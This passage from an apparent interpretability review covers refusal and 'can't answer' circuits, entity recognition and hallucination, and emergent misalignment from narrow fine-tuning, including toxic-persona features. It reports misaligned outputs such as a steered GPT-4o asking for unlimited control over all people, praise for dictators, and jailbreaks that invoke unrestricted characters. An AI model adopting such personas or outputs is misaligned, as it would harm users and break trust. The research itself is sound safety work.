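After steering, the model still got about 7% of the questions wrong, or roughly nine. The "correct answer" feature was more active on the wrong option in the same share of questions. If these are the same questions, steering fixed attention in every case where the feature was still more active on the right option. Otherwise, something else is also interfering.

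Steering the "harm detection" feature worked less well than steering against "refuse and redirect". Weakening "harm detection" on the right option did not consistently restore accuracy. Strengthening it on the wrong option, to make that option look more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%, but this required steering in earlier layers, and in more of them, than steering against "refuse and redirect" did.

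Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model's assessment of harm is spread over many features and layers, which would explain the asymmetry. If ten features mark the right option as harmful, removing one leaves the other nine, whereas researchers can strengthen a single feature on the wrong option until it outweighs them all. They also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with the part of the activations that their features don't capture, so the two labelled features are only part of the mechanism.

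In the 81% result, the model gave the right answer more often once the wrong one looked more harmful. So the mechanism seems to steer attention away from whichever option is marked as more harmful, rather than specifically withholding the truth.

### Interference without inhibition

This is among the clearest cases of one mechanism interfering with another inside a language model. Kamath and colleagues had identified the answer-selecting heads on ordinary questions, without reference to refusal, whereas Deng and colleagues had defined their continuation heads by their opposition to it. The harm-pressure study also measured the affected mechanism directly, by where its heads attended, and reversed the change by intervening at those heads.

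"Refuse and redirect" changes where the heads attend but doesn't switch off the "correct answer" feature, so it isn't inhibition in the strict sense. Features for familiar names do switch off the default "can't answer" response, which is closer to strict inhibition. Nobody has shown that the heads that select answers can weaken "refuse and redirect" in turn, and the researchers did not test this, so there is no evidence here that refusing and answering suppress each other.

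The mechanism's origin is also unclear. Before fine-tuning, the base model answered all the questions correctly, even when the user stated a harmful intent. Fine-tuning might have built the connection between the "refuse and redirect" feature and these heads, or the connection might already have existed and fine-tuning only made the feature active in this new context. Measuring the same interaction in the base model's weights would help distinguish these possibilities.

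The most important gap in the evidence for the bidding picture is generality. The behaviour is specific to a format in which the model has to pick one of two letters. In an open-ended reply, it can decline, warn the user or answer vaguely, and different components may determine which it does. The researchers searched for other features that interact negatively with "refuse and redirect" at the same heads. They found one for users who list medical symptoms, where the model usually declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. If the same feature controls what the model withholds in all three situations, it would meet one requirement for a value, which is to influence behaviour in the same way in different contexts. The interactions alone don't establish this, and the researchers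 reported accuracy gains from steering only for the multiple-choice questions.

It is also unknown whether "refuse and redirect" plays a part in the jailbreak. The two studies used different sets of features, and the jailbreak graphs could not show what drove attention. Applying the newer method to the start of the sentence where the model finally refused would show which features direct the heads there. Outside researchers can't easily do this because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Anthropic's researchers ask readers to treat the harm-pressure results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting, rather than like a mature paper.

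## A default "can't answer" response that familiar names switch off

Claude 3.5 Haiku also declines harmless questions when it lacks the information to answer them. Michael Batkin is an invented name, and when a user asks which sport he plays, the model outputs an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him. When it continues the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it produces "Pickleball". Guessing a sport is reasonable for a text predictor, because such sentences almost always end with one. Fine-tuning trains the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant, and Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit responsible.

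### Batkin and Jordan

The researchers began with an attribution graph for the first word of the apology. Features related to sports pushed the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are also active in other conversations when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it has too little information.

Features that respond to almost any human-assistant conversation directly activate the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features also activate the "can't answer" features. They receive input from the words "Michael Batkin" and from a general first-name feature, so they too seem to activate whenever a name appears, unless something stops them.

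When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Attribution graphs omit inactive features, so the researchers traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features were all inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which had inhibitory edges to the "can't answer" features.

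A simplified version of the circuit is

input to "can't answer" = A + U − K,

where A comes from the assistant features, U from the "unknown name" features and K from the "known entity" and "known answer" features. Suppose A is always 2. If Batkin's name gives U = 1 and K = 0, the input is 3 and the model declines. If Jordan's gives U = 0 and K = 4, the input is −2, the "can't answer" features stay off, and the sports features determine the reply.

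Only the term K represents inhibition. On the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" and sports features push the output in different directions, but the graph doesn't show either group making the other less active. The circuit therefore only partly resembles disinhibition in the brain's basal ganglia, where switching off an inhibitor releases a movement. A familiar name does switch off the "can't answer" features, but they may have been outweighing the answer rather than inhibiting it.

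### Interventions in both directions

Lindsey and colleagues then activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, which weakened the "can't answer" features and led the model to name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The intervention seems to have removed the obstacle to answering, so the model guessed, much as it does without the chat format. If the intervention had worked by inserting facts about Jordan, the model should have answered "basketball" rather than "chess".

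The researchers found a similar circuit when they asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, a colleague of theirs. The model responded that it could not confidently name one, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. Activating those features inhibited both the "can't answer" and the "unknown name" features and caused the model to produce a made-up answer. Stronger activation increased the effect, which makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation.

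### A familiar name without a known answer

When asked about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write.

Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active here, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name without being able to recall one of his papers, and recognition was enough to suppress the default response. Once it began to answer, it produced a plausible guess. In the simplified formula, K might be 2.5 instead of 4, which would leave the "can't answer" features too weak to prevent the mistake.

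When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the "known" features on this prompt, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. This experiment tests inhibition directly. Few of the refusal studies ran such a test on components with opposite effects on the reply.

The result also shows that "known answer" is a misleading label, since those features were active when the model had no correct answer. They may respond to something closer to familiarity, which usually, but not always, accompanies knowledge. This explains one kind of hallucination, the confident invention of facts, but models can also hallucinate for other reasons, such as having learned something false.

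### Recognition features in Gemma

Independent evidence came first from open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. They asked the models about tens of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

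They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name and scored every feature by

separation = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active).

A feature active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65 as an unknown-entity feature. For known-entity features, the unknown rate is subtracted from the known rate. To find general features, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of entity and picked the feature with the highest such score. They also excluded features that were often active on random text. The best features were in the middle layers. One known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

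The researchers next put 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question, while strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. Changing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

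The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream, so these figures don't measure how much the features matter in an ordinary run. Steering this strong can also be erratic. Gemma 2 2B didn't recognise the player Leo Barnhorst, but without steering it gave his birthplace as Berlin. With the unknown-entity feature added at strengths of 200 to 400, it replied that it lacked the information. At 500 its reply described him as a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths its replies became partly garbled. The removal experiment is better evidence that the chat model uses this direction, because it adds nothing to the stream.

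The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before fine-tuning, but their features also affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning reused an existing ability to recognise entities. Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit may have developed the same way, with fine-tuning adding the default "can't answer" response and connecting entity recognition to it.

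The Gemma experiments support the idea that recognition controls whether a model declines to answer, but they don't confirm the inhibitory connection found in Claude. Ferrando and colleagues measured how each feature affected refusals and attention, but they didn't measure whether the known-entity feature lowers the activity of features that produce refusals.

### Recognition also changes attention

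The Gemma study found a second way recognition could affect answers. In Gemma 2 2B, certain later attention heads attend from the end of the prompt to the entity's name and extract facts about it, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. For Kawhi Leonard, a basketball player, one of these heads promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors".

Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the known-entity feature on unknown names and the unknown-entity feature on known names, then averaged the change in attention over later heads. They compared each result with the effects of ten random features at the same strength. The table shows the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which the recognition feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

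| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity feature did better, at 9 of 10. For the Gemma models, the researchers produced this effect with at most a quarter of the intervention strength they had used to change refusals.

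An unfamiliar name can therefore make an answer less likely in two ways, by promoting a refusal and by reducing how much information the model takes from the name. The second effect comes from a change in where attention heads attend and need not involve any component that promotes refusal. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku could not have revealed this change because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, graphs built from transcoders omit the computations that direct attention.

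### Other models and languages

Recognising an entity and declining to answer are separable. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, and found that their activations distinguished real entities from invented ones almost perfectly, even at 1.5 billion parameters. Yet the models gave only two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers about athletes. They evidently have the recognition signal but lack a default strong enough to make them decline.

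*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which also covers Bielik, reports that steering suppresses refusals as easily as it induces them, whereas in Gemma 2 2B inducing them was much easier. It also warns that a system that declines to answer whenever familiarity is low would decline questions about obscure but real entities more often.

An informal replication posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, used the base model, which has no default refusal. For "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model's top prediction was golf, with basketball at 3.4%. Adding the 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability of basketball to 8.7% at their normal strength and 12.5% at double strength. At five times normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%.

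The post presents this as evidence that recognition features can induce hallucination. But the added features presumably include ones for basketball, so the experiment may only have transferred facts about Jordan. The base model was also already guessing a sport rather than refusing, so the replication doesn't test the inhibition that Lindsey and colleagues described.

In its ablations, removing the 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about as much. Removing 106 features shared by Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein had very little effect. Recognition in this model may be spread over many features, or the transcoders may have failed to isolate the important ones.

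The same method was less reliable in Arabic. Adding Jordan's features at normal strength raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%, but adding them at double strength lowered it to 5.2%. Features for the Eiffel Tower still worked at double strength, though they promoted "Dubai", the model's wrong answer for the tower's location in Arabic. Two entities are too few to show that Arabic circuits are generally more fragile. Recognition may depend little on language. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured recognition by whether models could state a specific fact about a name, and found that switching from English to Chinese prompts changed each group's recognition rate by at most 4 percentage points.

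### Models that lean towards answering

In some models, answering rather than declining looks like the default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with questions that have no definite answer or whose supporting text lacks the necessary information. For each question, they measured

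margin = (highest logit of a token that begins an answer) − (highest logit of a token that begins an abstention).

The margin was lower on unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But it still favoured answering 27% of these questions. Contributions towards answering built up until about 80% of the way through the layers, even when the model eventually declined. Components that favoured declining tended to act later and often failed to reverse the margin.

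This result and the circuit in Claude could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. The unanswerable questions often concern familiar things, so recognition could suppress a refusal as it did for Karpathy. A list of contributions to the margin would also not reveal this kind of inhibition, because a late component that an early feature had switched off would only appear to contribute less.

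The labels for these components can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues classify a component by how its contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether that contribution is positive or negative. A component that contributes −1 on answerable questions and −5 on unanswerable ones would count as "commitment-promoting", although it favours declining on both. This may help explain why removing the "commitment-promoting" components unexpectedly changed far more refusals into answers than answers into refusals.

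### Gaps in the traced circuit

Lindsey and colleagues had to use intervention strengths well above the features' activations on the original prompts, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Other features could provide some of the inhibition, and the effect on attention seen in Gemma could also contribute.

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt also didn't produce a refusal, so these features don't control refusals by themselves. This is consistent with the circuit, because the "known" features would still have been inhibiting the "can't answer" features. In the simplified formula, raising U from 0 to 1 for Jordan changes the input only from −2 to −1.

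Steering experiments leave open whether a model ordinarily uses the features that researchers can use to change its behaviour. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines this for directions that separate known from unknown entities, including in Llama 3.1 8B. It also counts refusals for lack of knowledge separately from safety refusals, which matters because the two can use similar words.

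### A default and an exception

On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features are inactive because the default doesn't apply, much as a program skips a warning once a check has passed. "Basketball" is both the honest answer and the helpful one, so the circuit's behavior here doesn't show a conflict between honesty and helpfulness.

The "known" features respond to familiarity, and activating them made the model name a sport at random, so they don't act like a value of helpfulness either. In the Karpathy case, the features that could have prevented the mistake weakened because his name was familiar. A value of honesty should have opposed answering, because the model had no reliable answer.

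The bidding picture can accommodate this by treating caution as a value whose strength falls when a name is familiar, but that would only redescribe the inhibition. The "known" features would then be part of the context that sets the strength of a bid, rather than a rival bidder. Slightly better evidence suggests that recognition affects more than the wording of an apology. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, strengthening the unknown-entity feature shifted the answer from "Yes" towards "No". This fits a feature that represents unfamiliarity, but such a feature need not favour any outcome.

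Lindsey and colleagues showed that the "known" features weaken the "can't answer" features but did not show the reverse. Testing for mutual suppression would require activating "can't answer" features in early layers on the Jordan prompt and checking whether "known" features in later layers become less active.

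## Persona features in models fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour

Fine-tuning made Claude 3.5 Haiku decline questions it couldn't answer by default, as Anthropic intended, but it can also change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. They call this spread from a narrow kind of bad behaviour to unrelated areas "emergent misalignment".

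The size of the effect depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. When the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code alone can't explain the misalignment, so researchers have looked inside the models for what connects insecure code to unrelated misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators.

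### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Besides insecure code, they used bad advice in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features, on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. It has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any one token. The comparison then had five steps:

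1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 prompts, which are likely to draw out misaligned answers, and record every feature's activation.
2. Average each feature over all tokens and prompts, and compute change = (average after fine-tuning) − (average before).
3. Rank the features by this change, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
4. Add each of these features to the original model's activations and measure how often its answers become misaligned. For the 40 most effective features, find the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
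5. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment, and check that subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduces it.

Steps 4 and 5 matter because a feature's activation can rise without affecting the model's behaviour. But the procedure keeps only features whose activation rises, so it can't show which features fine-tuning weakened.

### The "toxic persona" feature

One of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made their answers less malicious. When a user offered the steered GPT-4o one wish, its output was a request for unlimited control over the lives of all people.

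The feature's label is better supported than most. In GPT-4o's pre-training text, the feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In real chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. When one of these character jailbreaks was paired with an ordinary prompt, the feature's peak activation was higher on the jailbreak 96% of the time. It was higher 93% of the time when the comparison was a jailbreak that didn't involve a character. Wang and colleagues call it a persona feature because it responds to a kind of character and shifts many behaviours together.

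The researchers also tested why fine-tuning would strengthen the toxic persona feature. They added it to the original GPT-4o and measured the loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training can therefore make bad medical advice more likely by making this persona more active, which also affects answers on other subjects.

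When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, but none of the model's answers counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples when the training data was health advice and at 75% when it was code. This delay could mean that a push toward misaligned answers had to outgrow an opposing push, or that the feature had no effect on answers until its activity passed some threshold.

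Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, whereas a "sarcasm/satire" feature could make it give false answers. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active. So emergent misalignment seems to involve a mixture of characters, in proportions that depend on the training data.

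Persona features recur across situations, as the components of a value should, but it is less clear whether they track outcomes. The steered GPT-4o sounded like a comically evil character, and a feature could produce that voice without favouring any particular outcome.

### Reversing the change with a little more training

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, with 0.5% of answers misaligned.

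This is very little data for relearning how to be a harmless assistant, so the original fine-tuning probably left most of that behaviour intact. But the reversal was incomplete. After the model was retrained on health advice, its toxic persona feature was still more active than in the original GPT-4o, and it wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code. Further training in another field may suppress the spread of the bad behaviour without removing its source.

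### Four open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the same kind of comparison to four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes caused by the subject matter alone should cancel out. They also looked at the features that fell most, which the OpenAI study had left out.

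Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to harm. Among those that did, features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in the harmful models, while features related to refusal, help in a crisis, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

Vetter and colleagues then picked 25 to 39 candidates per model and steered with one feature at a time. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another model judge the 240 answers. The table compares the highest rate of misaligned answers from steering a well-behaved model with the highest rate from fine-tuning. The steering figure only counts runs in which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

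| Model | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate, steering | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The 62.1% rate came from a feature for jailbreaks that demand an evil or uncensored assistant. It is higher than any rate fine-tuning produced, so it overstates how much the feature contributes in the fine-tuned model. Random features from the same list of those that had risen almost never caused misalignment in the three models tested. Their best rates averaged 0.2% or less across features, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen ones. How much a feature had risen didn't predict how much misalignment it could cause.

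Steering also reversed the misalignment. Subtracting a feature for villainous declarations lowered Gemma 2's rate of misaligned answers to below 1% in all three fields. Strengthening a feature that fine-tuning had weakened could be almost as effective. A feature for claims about the assistant's role lowered the rate in the medical version of Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%, and one for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered it in Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.3%. These are the best results among many features and steering strengths, all scored on the same eight questions, so results on new questions would probably be somewhat worse.

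### Where the features come from

The autoencoder in the OpenAI study learned its features from the base model's activations, so the toxic persona existed before the fine-tuning. The open-weight models' original pre-training text isn't public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages from Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, for the pages that most activated each of 23 features.

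Some features were most active on descriptions of fictional villains, often from fan sites, or on accounts of coercion and abuse. Features for sarcasm and jailbreaks had no single subject. The sarcasm features responded to blogs and opinion pieces with an ironic tone, and the jailbreak features responded to texts about getting around restrictions. This kind of search finds pages that activate a feature, but the model may have learned the feature from other pages during pre-training.

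Fine-tuning on such pages didn't produce clear misalignment when Vetter and colleagues turned the human-written text into replies with little change. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. But when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that a model wrote from the same pages, it gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones less than 10% of the time. Questions and answers based on random pages raised the misalignment rate to only 4.0% at the same learning rate, so content matters as well as format.

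Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pre-training to the assistant's role instead of teaching the model a new one. This would explain why raw descriptions of villains have little effect, since they don't show an assistant behaving like one.

### One misalignment direction or several

Researchers can also look for personas without an autoencoder. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) took the average difference between a model's activations under an "evil" system prompt and those under a kind one, much as is done to find the refusal direction. Subtracting the resulting vector weakens the trait. Oddly, adding it during fine-tuning can also help prevent the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If researchers supply the shift toward "evil" themselves, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and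 the shift disappears once researchers stop adding the vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these vectors form early in pre-training and keep changing throughout it, but change most near the beginning.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers to find a misalignment direction. These directions were similar across models trained on different bad advice, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from other models made them more aligned.

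Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical replies after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other describing the same speaker as careful, so any difference in activations came from the description. The directions of these differences overlapped across four unrelated fields far more than random directions would. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

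The zero result is less impressive than it looks, because the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, so it had no bad advice to generalise from. The model's answers also didn't show the contrast between insecure and educational code. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on educational code.

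The overlap may extend to attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 heads by how far each one's fine-tuned output moved the original model along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output:

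| Bad advice used | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but the differences from random heads are large for finance and sports. In another test, the three shared heads from one version partly reproduced the effect of the matching heads in another version on which of two fixed answers that second version favoured. The results suggest that training on different kinds of bad advice changes some of the same components, but they don't show that these heads inhibit anything.

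Much of the agreement may arise because all three kinds of advice come in the same format, though. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also included insecure code. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. Changing the format of training data while keeping its content also cut misalignment by about half on average. So probably no single direction controls emergent misalignment in every fine-tuned model.

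### A direction for the assistant character

The features that fell in the open-weight models included some for the model's identity as an assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents this identity. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, and averaged each model's activations for every character. The main dimension along which the averages differed ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant sat near the consultants' end. They then defined

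assistant axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average over the other characters).

Steering toward the assistant end strengthened helpful and harmless behaviour. Steering away from it made the models more likely to present themselves as someone else, and at high strengths they often spoke in a mystical, theatrical style. Long conversations with emotionally distressed users could move a model away from the assistant end without any steering. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful replies. Gemma's public base model had almost the same main dimensions of character as its chat model, although Lu and colleagues tested this on text written by the chat model.

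The far end of this axis includes poets and hermits as well as evil characters, so moving a model toward that end need not make it malicious. Any difference between two averages gives a direction with two ends, so the axis having two ends doesn't show that the model itself represents "assistant" and "not assistant" as opposite values of one quantity.

### Three readings of the same change

Jailbreak features rise and assistant features fall after fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that a toxic persona competes with an assistant persona and suppresses it. The comparison is between two models with different weights, whereas inhibition takes place while a single model runs. Training could raise a jailbreak feature and lower an assistant feature through separate, unconnected changes to the weights.

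Some of the drop might come from how the features were measured rather than from a change in the model's processing. If the recorded text includes each model's own replies, the activation of a feature for empathetic language will fall because the misaligned model writes fewer kind words. The autoencoders for Llama and Qwen also keep only 64 features per token, so a feature that rises can displace another, as could happen in Kendiukhov's gene networks. That limit can't explain the similar changes in the Gemma models, whose autoencoders don't fix the number of active features.

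At least three explanations remain. On the *rival personas* reading, separate mechanisms for an assistant and for worse characters are active together and push toward different replies, and fine-tuning strengthens the worse ones. These mechanisms may also inhibit each other. On the *one axis* reading, both features measure a single quantity x. The jailbreak feature measures how far x is above zero and the assistant feature how far it is below, so one must fall as the other rises. On the *changed default* reading, fine-tuning changes the character the model adopts before the prompt favours any particular one, and the old character is mostly simply not activated.

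The steering results fit all three explanations, because either weakening a villain feature or strengthening an assistant feature would restore good behaviour whether the two features are rivals, opposite ends of one axis or parts of a default.

A single axis is hard to reconcile with the unrelated directions for code and medical advice, or with the different behaviours that toxic and sarcastic features produce. Lu and colleagues also needed between 4 and 19 dimensions to capture 70% of the variation between characters. One axis might still separate the assistant from everything else, while the many bad characters differ from one another in other ways.

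The misalignment must involve more than the loss of refusals, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. This result counts against the simplest account of how the default changes, which is that fine-tuning wears away safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. A switch in the model's default from one character to another fits better, and would also explain why 120 examples can change it back.

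But that default can't have shifted equally for every prompt. Li and colleagues measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from those of the fine-tuning data. The farther away a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Yet the toxic persona feature's activation on any one of OpenAI's 44 prompts identified the misaligned models quite accurately. These results suggest a broad shift that is larger on prompts resembling the fine-tuning data.

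Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08. But it was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma 3. The result is stronger evidence against a uniform switch than against personas.

Slight evidence suggests that two characters can be active at once. When Gemma 3 was steered toward its evil-assistant feature, its output sometimes included a note that its cruel plans were hypothetical. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes included references to a "bad boy" persona. Neither observation shows that one character's features weaken another's, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know how the features interact.

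### Measurements that would separate them

Suppose fine-tuning raises a jailbreak feature from 1 to 4 and lowers an assistant feature from 4 to 1. A researcher could return the jailbreak feature to 1 in an early layer of the fine-tuned model, keep the text the same, and measure the assistant feature in a later layer.

| Reading | Assistant feature afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rival personas with inhibition | Rises toward 4 |
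| Rival personas without inhibition | Stays near 1 |
| One axis | Rises toward 4 |
| Changed default | Stays near 1 |

If the assistant feature rises, the researcher still has to distinguish inhibition from a shared axis. On a shared axis, the jailbreak feature's direction d overlaps with the direction e that activates the assistant feature, so changing one changes the other automatically. Removing the overlap gives

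d′ = d − (d · e) · e,

where e has length 1. If the assistant feature still rises when the researcher subtracts d′ instead of d, the layers in between must be computing the effect, and a negative edge in an attribution graph should show the route. If it no longer rises, the overlap was probably responsible. A random vector of the same length, also without overlap, could serve as a control.

If the assistant feature stays near 1, the two characters may be active together. To test this, the researcher could measure the average shift in activations on neutral prompts and subtract that vector everywhere. If only a default has changed, this should restore good behaviour about equally on all prompts. If the two characters compete and their strength depends on the context, misalignment should remain on the prompts that activate the bad character most, and on those prompts both features should contribute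 to the logits with opposite signs.

Vetter and colleagues had autoencoders for layers 7, 11 and 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and did most of their steering in layer 11. They could run the first test by changing the jailbreak feature in layer 11 and measuring the assistant feature in layer 15, then swap the two features to test the other direction.

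## Action selection in the basal ganglia as a comparison

Neuroscientists have studied competition between circuits for much longer than interpretability researchers have. In the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brains of all vertebrates, inhibition seems to settle this competition. Models of the basal ganglia specify what a bid is, how one option wins and what happens to the losing options, so researchers can check language models for each part separately.

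### The selection problem

An animal's brain has many systems that can each start an action, but they share one set of muscles. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, say that a selection problem arises whenever two or more systems compete for the same limited resource. They describe these systems as "bidding", the word Pope and Turner used for shards 23 years later.

Their example is an animal that can feed, drink or flee. Each option has a salience, a single number for its urgency. Salience depends on conditions outside the animal, such as the sight of food, and inside it, such as its energy reserves. Because every salience is on the same scale, the brain can compare hunger with danger.

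A good selection mechanism should switch fully to the leading option even if its lead is slight, and stop the rejected options from distorting the selected movement. It should also avoid dithering. Otherwise, an animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty might take one bite, become slightly more thirsty than hungry, take one sip and turn back to the food.

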